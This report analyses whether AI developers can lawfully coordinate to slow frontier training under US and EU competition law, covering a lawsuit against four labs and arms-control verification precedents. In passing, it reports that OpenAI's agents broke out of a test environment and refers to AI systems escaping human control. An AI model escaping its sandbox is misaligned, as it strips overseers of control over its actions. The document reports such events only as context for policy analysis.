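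Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, so it also has to follow the rules for listed companies. The main American rule on selective disclosure is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation FD. If a company gives important non-public information to market professionals, such as brokers and fund managers, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must also tell the public, and must do so at the same time if the disclosure was intentional. The rule exempts disclosures to recipients who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so it shouldn't prevent Anthropic from showing its records to METR on those terms.

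Regulation FD doesn't cover rivals as such, but some of Anthropic's rivals are also its shareholders. Google and Amazon each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Microsoft also bought shares in a private placement alongside the public offering, as did Google's parent company, Alphabet.

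If Anthropic privately told Google that it was extending its delay, investors might well consider the news important, since Anthropic disclosed the original delay in its prospectus. A confidentiality agreement could satisfy Regulation FD, but Google would risk breaking insider trading law if it traded Anthropic shares based on the news. Google would have to keep the information from the staff who manage its stake. Anthropic could avoid these problems by publishing a yes-or-no certificate, but rivals that disclosed nothing would see it too.

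## When would the exchange break competition law?

A certificate that hides every figure could still help developers break competition law if it certifies a limit that rivals agreed among themselves. In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every business contract restrains trade a little, so courts enforce the section only against unreasonable restraints.

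Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, or *per se*, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the defendants can't argue that it did no harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Holland & Knight considers the choice between the two standards decisive for agreements to slow. The choice has serious consequences because the Justice Department can prosecute violations as crimes, and private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses.

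### Agreeing, exchanging facts and deciding alone

Suppose developers A and B both planned to start a training run in November, and both end up starting in January. They could have got there in three ways:

- A and B agreed to wait. This is an agreement to limit output, even if they never wrote it down, and a court might condemn it outright.
- A and B told each other their dates in confidence, promised nothing, and each decided to wait. Courts judge such an exchange under the rule of reason, but they may also treat it as evidence of an unspoken agreement.
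- A announced its delay to investors, and B read the news and decided to wait. This is lawful even if A hoped that B would follow, because section 1 applies only to agreements.

OpenAI's charter shows how easily unilateral conduct turns into coordinated conduct. The company promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and that doing both might amount to an agreement to restrict output.

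Even a public statement can create legal risk if it amounts to an offer to rivals. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which published advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a conference call how the company would end a price war with its only competitor. The Federal Trade Commission called this an invitation to collude, under a separate law that doesn't require an agreement, and Valassis settled in 2006. Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow if others verifiably did so was similarly conditional, but it was much vaguer and depended on a verification system that didn't exist.

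*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies the same distinctions to Alaga and Schuett's designs for coordinated pausing. Voluntary pausing carries little risk because each developer decides for itself. A legal duty to pause is also safe because developers who obey a statute are not conspiring. A contract between developers to pause together carries the most risk. Using a mutual auditor is easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still stop another's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts with the auditor as a joint limit on output.

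Commitments, notices, checks and penalties make a pause work, but Felstead observes that they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Exchanging facts might be enough in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma developers also need a promise and a threat to punish anyone who breaks it, and these are much harder to defend in court than an exchange of facts.

### How courts judge an exchange of facts

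Three American cases set out most of the test. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes supplied about 90% of the market in the south-eastern United States. When asked, each would tell a competitor the price it had last charged or quoted to a particular customer. The Supreme Court found a violation even though the firms had not agreed to charge the same prices, because the exchanges tended to keep prices from falling in a market with relatively few sellers and nearly identical products.

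*United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) concerned plasterboard makers who phoned competitors to check the prices their customers claimed to have been offered. They said they did this to comply with another law, which let them give a customer a special discount to match a rival's offer. The Supreme Court rejected the excuse because they could satisfy that law without calling their competitors. Developers who say they must exchange facts for safety should similarly expect to be asked whether they could have achieved the same thing another way.

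The Court also said in *Gypsum* that exchanging information is not illegal in itself and can make a market more competitive. Judges should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Exchanges of current prices are the most likely to do harm.

In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an Exxon employee alleged that 14 oil companies, which employed 80% to 90% of the industry's workforce, had shared detailed salary data to hold down pay. They had used an outside consultant to process the data. A federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed under the rule of reason and asked, among other things:

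- **How current is the information?** Old figures say less about what a competitor will do next.
- **How specific is it?** An average across many companies is safer than a fact about one of them.
- **How private is it?** Published figures can help customers and workers as well as competitors. In *Todd*, employees couldn't see the salary data.
- **How concentrated is the market?** The fewer companies there are, the more easily they can coordinate.

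The last question, market concentration, is a problem for frontier AI. American agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. Four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines class any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Six equal companies would score about 1,667. The real figure depends on how a court defines the market, such as whether it includes cheaper models that are some months behind the frontier.

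Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in recent cases about pricing software, two federal appeals courts have focused on whether the software pools competitors' non-public information. The claim can go ahead if it does, but fails if the software uses each client's data separately. One of these rulings is probably the Third Circuit decision described in Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), which revived a case in which companies shared pricing software. The same reasoning would apply to an evaluator who combined several developers' private records.

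### A total, a date and a certificate

The four questions lead to different answers for three things that developers might disclose.

| Disclosure | How current? | How specific? | How private? | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute used by all developers, published each quarter | Past quarter | Combined figure | Public | Low, with enough contributors |
| A rival's next training date, told in confidence | Future | One company's plan | Known only to rivals | High |
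| A third party's certificate of compliance | Current | Yes or no for each company | Depends on the scheme | Depends on who set the limit |

Until they withdrew it in 2023, American agencies had a rule of thumb for the first case, which they wrote for health care but lawyers also used in other industries. The agencies would not normally challenge an exchange if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure, and none supplied more than 25% of it. The rule is still a useful yardstick. A total for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI would not meet it because there are only four contributors. Adding Meta and Microsoft would provide enough contributors, but the total would still fail if one of the six used more than 25% of the compute.

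Combined figures released after a delay can't confirm that any one developer has slowed. Confirming that requires recent information about individual companies, which is the kind most likely to break competition law if shared.

Knowing a rival's next training date could let a developer relax its own schedule. If two developers exchanged dates privately and both then postponed their runs, a court could easily infer that they had agreed to do so. Anthropic ran much less risk when it disclosed its delay in its prospectus, because it had an obvious reason to tell investors and the public learned the news at the same time as its rivals.

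A certificate hides the underlying figures, and its legality depends mostly on who set the limit. If Congress set it, the evaluator only confirms that a developer obeys the law. If each developer chose and published its own limit, and did not do so in exchange for a rival's promise, an evaluator can report whether the developer complied without there being any agreement between rivals. But if rivals set the limit together, the certificate helps them enforce a limit on output, and better cryptography would not change that.

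### Can safety excuse a limit on output?

The Supreme Court has twice rejected arguments that an agreement between competitors served the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous engineering. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

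*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) involved roughly 100 private lawyers in Washington, DC, who represented poor defendants at the city's expense. In 1983 they refused new cases until the city paid them more, and it gave in within about two weeks. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that the increase had improved legal representation, but it still condemned the boycott *per se*. It compared *per se* rules to speed limits, which apply even when breaking them hurts no one.

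These decisions count against developers who argue that they must slow together because competition is too dangerous. Slowing might differ because, as Felstead notes, a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the developers. A court might therefore treat a monitored pause more leniently than an ordinary cartel. But the engineers could have made much the same argument, since dangerous buildings also hurt people who never hired the engineer.

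The best contrary argument relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which covers restraints that are secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. For instance, two companies that form a joint venture may promise not to undercut it. Courts judge such promises under the rule of reason. According to the French technology site Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the doctrine protects agreements to prevent catastrophe and that these agreements increase output and promote competition.

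Suppose developers jointly designed a test of whether a model would break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and agreed to hold back any model until it passed. This agreement is a plausible ancillary restraint, because each delay would serve the safety project and end when the developer fixed the problem. A fixed cap on everyone's training compute, however safe the models turned out to be, would be much harder to defend as an ancillary restraint. The capability thresholds that Amodei prefers are closer to the test agreement, though he wants the government to impose them.

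Developers would also have to show that they needed to act together. A plaintiff could reply that Anthropic delayed a training run and OpenAI paused, each on its own, and that Zuckerberg says companies already have good reasons to be careful. The developers' best answer would be that a company can sustain a short delay alone but not a long one, which is plausible but hard to prove. Lawrence's claim about output also depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts would disagree about that in court.

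A court could also avoid the *per se* rule because it has no experience with this kind of agreement. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, since teams can't produce a league without agreeing on some rules. But the Court struck down the limits anyway, so developers could still lose under this more lenient test.

John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had limited their options by talking about slowing down, and that they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight similarly suggest that developers invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, argues that developers can do more together on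 safety than the debate about a waiver implies. But new wording would not protect an agreement whose real purpose was to slow everyone down, especially after the companies had announced that purpose.

### Carmakers that held back together

Governments have already acted against competitors who agreed to restrain a technology. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. According to the complaint, they could have fitted all their 1962 models with a device that reduced crankcase fumes, but they agreed to wait a year outside California.

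The companies had presented their work as cooperation on a public problem and had shared research and patents. They settled the same year through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls, restricted exchanges of confidential technical information, and required them to license certain patents for free. The companies admitted nothing and no court ruled on the evidence, so the case is a weak precedent, but it does show that the government took a joint delay of about a year seriously.

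European law is more explicit about technology. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Companies can defend a restriction if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

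In July 2021, the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had broken this rule between 2009 and 2014. Their engineers met regularly to discuss systems that inject a fluid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. Each also learned that the others would not clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The Commission did not need to find any agreement on prices to establish the breach. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total and spared Daimler, which had revealed the cartel.

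Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, the AI developers would hold back one that might endanger it. This would help them argue that consumers benefit, but they would still be limiting technical development. They could also repeat the carmakers' mistake by accident. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned in Clubic that developers who agreed not to deploy safety measures could face charges of colluding to keep quality down. A joint safety standard should therefore set a minimum that any developer is free to exceed.

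### What Europe's guidelines say about exchanges

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are stricter than American law about private exchanges. Under them, some exchanges are so likely to restrict competition that the Commission need not prove any actual effect. Examples include exchanges about future production capacity and future product features that matter to consumers. The date of a rival's next training run could fall into either category.

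A single private disclosure may be enough to break competition law, even if it isn't mutual. If A tells B its plans and B stays in the market without objecting, the Commission can presume that B took the information into account. B can protect itself by publicly distancing itself from the disclosure or reporting it to the authorities. A genuinely public announcement is safer, although the guidelines warn that companies can use announcements to signal to one another.

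The guidelines are more favourable to old or combined data, and to arrangements in which a third party receives the raw figures and passes on only what is necessary. But the third party can also break the law. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings and collected sales data for a cartel of plastic additive sellers. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2015, although the consultancy sold no additives. An evaluator such as METR would therefore have to ask whether the limit it was checking was lawful, as well as whether it could keep developers' secrets.

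### *Buist v. Anthropic*

American courts may soon have to apply these rules to AI. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this made subscriptions less valuable.

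Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, without leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

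They also say the coordination began with the July statement on pacing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. This point is weaker because employees signed that statement and it did not commit their companies to anything.

The public record is better evidence of talks than of an agreement to slow down. Nobody who endorsed Amodei's essay accepted a date or a limit. Altman's remark was about starting "the work of providing this confidence", which could just mean inviting evaluators in. The defendants can also note that Google and Anthropic released new models in the autumn. Lehane's comment is the most useful to the plaintiffs, since the companies' internal records might show what they discussed during those weeks.

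In the latest reported ruling, the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November). SpaceXAI had tried to separate and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The ruling leaves open the main questions of whether the companies agreed to anything and whether a court would condemn such an agreement outright.

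The plaintiffs complain that competitors decided among themselves to slow down. They accept that AI may need to slow down for safety, and they do not object to the companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption. Even if the companies win, the risk of similar cases may deter others from exchanging information. Clubic notes that a government investigation of this kind could last for years, require millions of pages of documents and involve the devices of several hundred employees, even if investigators found no wrongdoing.

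## What legal routes are there, and should there be an exemption?

Developers who want to avoid a case like *Buist* have six possible routes in the United States. The table starts with the route that requires the least government action, and the times are rough estimates.

| Route | Who acts | Time needed | What it protects | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate public commitments | Each developer alone | None | Decisions made without an agreement | Possible, but plaintiffs must prove an agreement |
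| Business review letter | Justice Department, on request | Months | The plan described in the request | Not covered |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Developers, by notifying the agencies | Up to 90 days after signing | Joint research and testing | Possible, but for single instead of triple damages |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The president and the Attorney General | Several months | Actions under an approved agreement | Developers get a defence |
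| Statutory exemption | Congress | Months or years | Whatever Congress lists | Barred within those limits |
| Legal duty to slow | Congress, then a regulator | Probably years | Obeying the law | Little basis for an antitrust claim |

None of these routes binds the European Commission, so developers that sell in Europe would also have to comply with its rules.

### Routes that already exist

A developer can commit publicly to slow down without anyone's permission, as Anthropic did when it delayed its training run. But it can't safely offer that commitment in exchange for a rival's, because the two would then have an agreement.

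Developers with a joint plan can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department replies that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead notes that even after a favourable letter, the department can still sue later. He suggests that laboratories may not have asked for one because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed. The department has traditionally aimed to answer questions about joint ventures and information exchanges within 60 to 90 days of receiving all the facts, and during the pandemic it promised to answer urgent health requests within seven days. But a letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented *Buist*.

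A letter would suit a scheme in which an evaluator certifies whether each developer has kept to a limit it chose for itself. The department could approve this without approving any agreement to slow. It would be much less likely to approve a joint cap on training compute.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act goes further for joint research. Congress passed the first version in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Courts must judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a contract, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of triple that amount. If a court found that a venture had cost 20 million subscribers $10 each, the developers would owe $200 million rather than $600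 million.

Felstead thinks the act would probably cover laboratories that jointly design safety tests or exchange technical benchmarks. Developers could therefore use it to agree on how to measure capability. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, so Felstead concludes that it may not cover a coordinated pause. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also describes the act's protection as partial. Felstead would amend the act to allow pauses tied to specific dangers, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

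Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the only existing route that could protect an actual agreement to slow. It lets the president invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps national defence. Officials must announce the meetings, attend them and keep a full transcript. The Attorney General must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. The agency held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect in August.

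Developers could not use this route without the president's support. Trump has dismissed the safety concerns as a "hoax", according to Business Today, so he is unlikely to find that slowing AI helps national defence.

### What the cybersecurity exemption allows

Congress already exempted one kind of exchange between competitors in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies may tell one another about cyber threats, such as the internet addresses an attacker is using, and about ways to defend against them. They may also help one another investigate an attack.

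The exemption applies only if companies share the information for cybersecurity purposes. They must also remove personal details unrelated to the threat. The act doesn't permit them to fix prices, divide up markets, or exchange customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". The date of a rival's next training run almost certainly counts as competitive planning, so an AI law that copied this wording would not exempt one of the facts developers most want to know.

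Other parts of the act would be useful to copy. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that companies keep trade secret protection for the information they share, that the public can't obtain it through freedom of information laws, and that federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity.

The act has been less reliable since its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress let it lapse during a government shutdown, then renewed it on 12 November until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before Trump signed a renewal on 3 February that lasted until the end of September. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) says this renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date. A further extension runs until 11 December.

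The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act to 2035. In early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns.

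The first lapse lasted six weeks, the same length as Anthropic's announced delay. If an AI exemption lapsed for that long during a slowdown, developers might stop exchanging reports, and a breach in that period could go unnoticed. A retroactive renewal would protect those who had kept sharing, but they couldn't count on one. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the exemption continue for any arrangement already under way.

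### Two proposals for AI

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a similar exemption that would let AI companies warn one another about cyberattacks, biological dangers, AI systems that escape human control, and Chinese companies that try to extract their data. Bloomberg reported that Congress had added the proposal to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

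The Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, is broader. Its central provision, which Felstead quotes, would protect any exchange of information or assistance intended to prevent, investigate or mitigate "a frontier model risk". The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

Under the Banks–Schiff proposal, OpenAI could warn Anthropic that its agents had escaped a test environment. It probably could not report how much compute it was using for capability research, unless that counted as information about loss of control. The Law Reform Institute's wording might cover such a report. Both texts protect the sharing of information, but neither clearly protects a joint promise to slow down. Protection for sharing information could be enough in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

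### What the agencies have said

From 2000 to 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies would presume a venture lawful if it fell within a "safety zone", for example if its members together had no more than 20% of the market. A research venture could also qualify if at least three independent efforts could take its place. A venture that included all the leading AI developers would probably have failed both tests.

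The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chair of the FTC, dissented and later said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance.

In one of the comments, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, former FTC general counsel Alden Abbott (2026) recommended safe harbours for joint AI research, safety testing and technical standards. He would exclude agreements on output and exchanges of sensitive information that a project does not need, so even this generally permissive proposal would not protect an agreement on pace.

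Officials have since been more open to guidance than to an exemption. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" but had to keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration. After Amodei's September essay, Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, which he compared to digging a moat around the companies' business.

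Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, said that existing law could accommodate safety work and that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he alluded to a 2014 policy statement as a possible model. In it, the agencies said that competitors who shared technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break competition law. A similar statement on AI could encourage developers to share warnings about dangerous behaviour, but it might not cover the pace of development. In October the Justice Department was reportedly still considering new guidance.

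### Do the developers need a waiver?

Amodei wrote that it would help for the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions", as quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He also mentioned antitrust waivers in a footnote. Lehane replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need a waiver to work together on safety and cited cooperation among airlines as a precedent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

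Lehane's and Amodei's positions are compatible if they refer to different activities. According to Asianet Newsable, the companies' talks appear to be about safety cooperation, not an agreement to slow. Lehane is probably right that such talks can go ahead under existing law. Amodei's concern is better founded if the companies want to set joint limits on training, because good intentions would not protect them from a private lawsuit.

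David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the request a pretext for a cartel. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly at the frontier and can simply slow down. He added that they already have commercial reasons to do so, because customers want reliable models and a cyberattack could expose the companies to huge liability claims.

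The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead the two companies are. With a long lead, each could pause for months without losing its position to outsiders, though it would still have to worry about the other. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are only a few months apart. Sacks also told the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence. Such an agreement between duopolists is the kind most likely to violate competition law, so his advice might require the waiver he opposes.

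Critics on the left are just as suspicious of the request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a "ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, says that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Supporters of an exemption can reply that legal uncertainty deters companies even from lawful cooperation. Felstead notes that a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general who needn't follow federal policy.

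Most contributors to a November debate in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another argued that agencies can correct bad guidance more easily than Congress can correct a bad law. That contributor also objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition, since the Supreme Court may have ruled this out in the engineers' case. At least one contributor thought any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance. The main weakness of guidance is that private plaintiffs can sue despite it.

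For joint testing and certificates of limits that developers set separately, guidance or a business review letter is probably enough. Developers who want a binding joint limit need more protection, but a legal duty would serve them better than an exemption. The duty would also apply to companies that refuse to join, and Congress or a regulator would set the limit instead of the companies that profit from it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Amodei wrote that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to pace AI, but it objects that newcomers would struggle to afford to comply with such rules. Congress could address this by applying the rules only to developers near the frontier.

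Competitors can legally lobby together for such a duty, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to the government since 1961. But Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, warns that congressional gridlock makes any new law hard to pass.

### Conditions that recur across the proposals

Existing laws and the proposals for AI share several conditions, which an exemption for mutual disclosure could adopt:

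- **Narrow subjects.** The Banks–Schiff proposal lists the threats that companies may discuss. A law for mutual disclosure could similarly list the compute totals and compliance reports that developers may exchange, while still prohibiting them from discussing prices, customers or launch plans.
- **Government presence.** Amodei wants officials to mediate, and section 708 requires them to attend. They could stop a discussion that moved from safety to sales.
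- **Public minutes.** Section 708 requires a transcript and generally lets the public see it. Developers could publish the limits they discussed and the reasons for them, while an evaluator kept each company's figures confidential.
- **Openness to smaller firms.** Some smaller technology companies fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest ones, PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports. They could help to write the standards without receiving information about unreleased models.
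- **An expiry date.** Felstead wants any permission to pause to be temporary, and section 708 agreements expire after five years unless the government renews them. An expiry date makes Congress or the agencies check whether the danger still justifies the restraint.

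## What did arms-control data exchanges achieve?

Even with legal protection, developers would have to design an exchange of information that their rivals could believe. Hostile governments have tried to do this for decades. Their arms-control agreements often combine five elements:

- an opening declaration of what each side has
- regular updates
- advance notice of named events, such as missile launches
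- inspections that compare the declarations with reality
- a permanent body for settling disputes

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011 to February 2026, had all five.

### What the United States and Russia told each other

Each country had 45 days to make its first declaration, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The table compares the figures first declared, from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, with figures from near the end of the exchange, given in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

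| | Limit | US, 2011 | US, March 2023 | Russia, 2011 | Russia, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,419 | 1,537 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 662 | 521 | 540 |
| All launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 759 |

The United States had to cut its forces to meet all three limits. Russia was already below two of them when the treaty began, so the treaty mostly stopped it from building up. Nobody knows how many weapons either country would have deployed without the treaty.

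These totals came from a database in which every missile and heavy bomber had its own identification number. The two sides updated it every six months and sent notices in between. Each had to report most changes within five days, give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, and announce missile launches at least a day ahead. Each also reported when a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association. By February 2023 they had exchanged 25,449 notices, or nearly six a day.

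Each side could also carry out 18 inspections a year. The US Department of State's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) explains that ten could be at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, an inspection worked roughly like this:

1. The inspectors named the base at short notice, and the base stopped moving its missiles.
2. The hosts stated how many warheads each missile there carried.
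3. The inspectors chose one missile.
4. The hosts opened it, with covers over the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

The hosts had to declare how many warheads each missile carried before they knew which one the inspectors would choose. Suppose a country had put more warheads than it declared on one missile in ten. If inspectors opened one missile at random on each of ten visits a year, they would have a 65% chance of finding a false declaration within a year and an 88% chance within two.

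A false entry in the database also had to match what the other side could see. Both countries had promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. If an American analyst spotted a Russian missile where the database listed none, that was a possible violation, whatever the missile was for.

The negotiators agreed on inspection rules so detailed that they listed the equipment inspectors could bring, including flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. A joint commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year to deal with anything the negotiators had missed, but it didn't settle every dispute. From 2018, Russia complained that it couldn't confirm that the Americans had made some converted submarine launch tubes and bombers unusable for nuclear weapons.

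### How the exchange broke down

The United States and Russia halted New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after carrying out 328, close to the maximum the treaty allowed. When the United States asked to resume in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites exempt, citing travel and visa restrictions that its own inspectors faced. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission four days before the scheduled start.

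President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, citing Western military support for Ukraine (The Moscow Times, 2026). Russia stopped sending data and most notices. The United States withheld its own six-monthly data in March and its daily notices in June, hoping to push Russia to comply. The exchange had run for twelve years and largely ended within four months, over a war unrelated to whether either side had exceeded the treaty's limits.

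Russia promised to stay within the limits anyway. But the State Department had already told Congress in January 2023 that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed below the warhead limit throughout 2022. Russia's last declaration had put it one warhead below the limit, and satellite images show missile silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carries.

The United States and Russia continued to notify each other of missile launches and major exercises after other notices stopped, because separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 covered them, according to the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). These notices help to keep either side from mistaking a test for an attack, so the sender benefits as much as the receiver. AI developers might keep warning one another about escaped AI agents or stolen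 models during a quarrel for the same reason. Reports on how fast a developer is advancing mainly help its rivals, so developers would probably stop sharing them early in a quarrel.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep voluntarily observing New START's terms if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded "like a good idea" but never formally took it up, and the treaty expired the following February. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate in 2026, RFE/RL reported. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not in dialogue.

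Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards arms limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). China has an estimated 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. China has long wanted the other two to make deep cuts first (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*).

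### Notice of military exercises

The Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, covers 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. It is meant to reassure neighbours and does not limit the size of their forces. Every year the members exchange details of their troops, major weapons and budgets. They must give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and invite foreign observers if it involves at least 13,000 troops. Each state must accept up to three inspections a year.

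Russia found ways around these rules. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their 2017 Zapad exercise, just under the threshold for observers, but several Western governments thought the real number was several times higher. The early notice rule also exempts exercises held without advance warning to the troops involved. Russia held one with about 150,000 troops in February 2014, as it was seizing Crimea.

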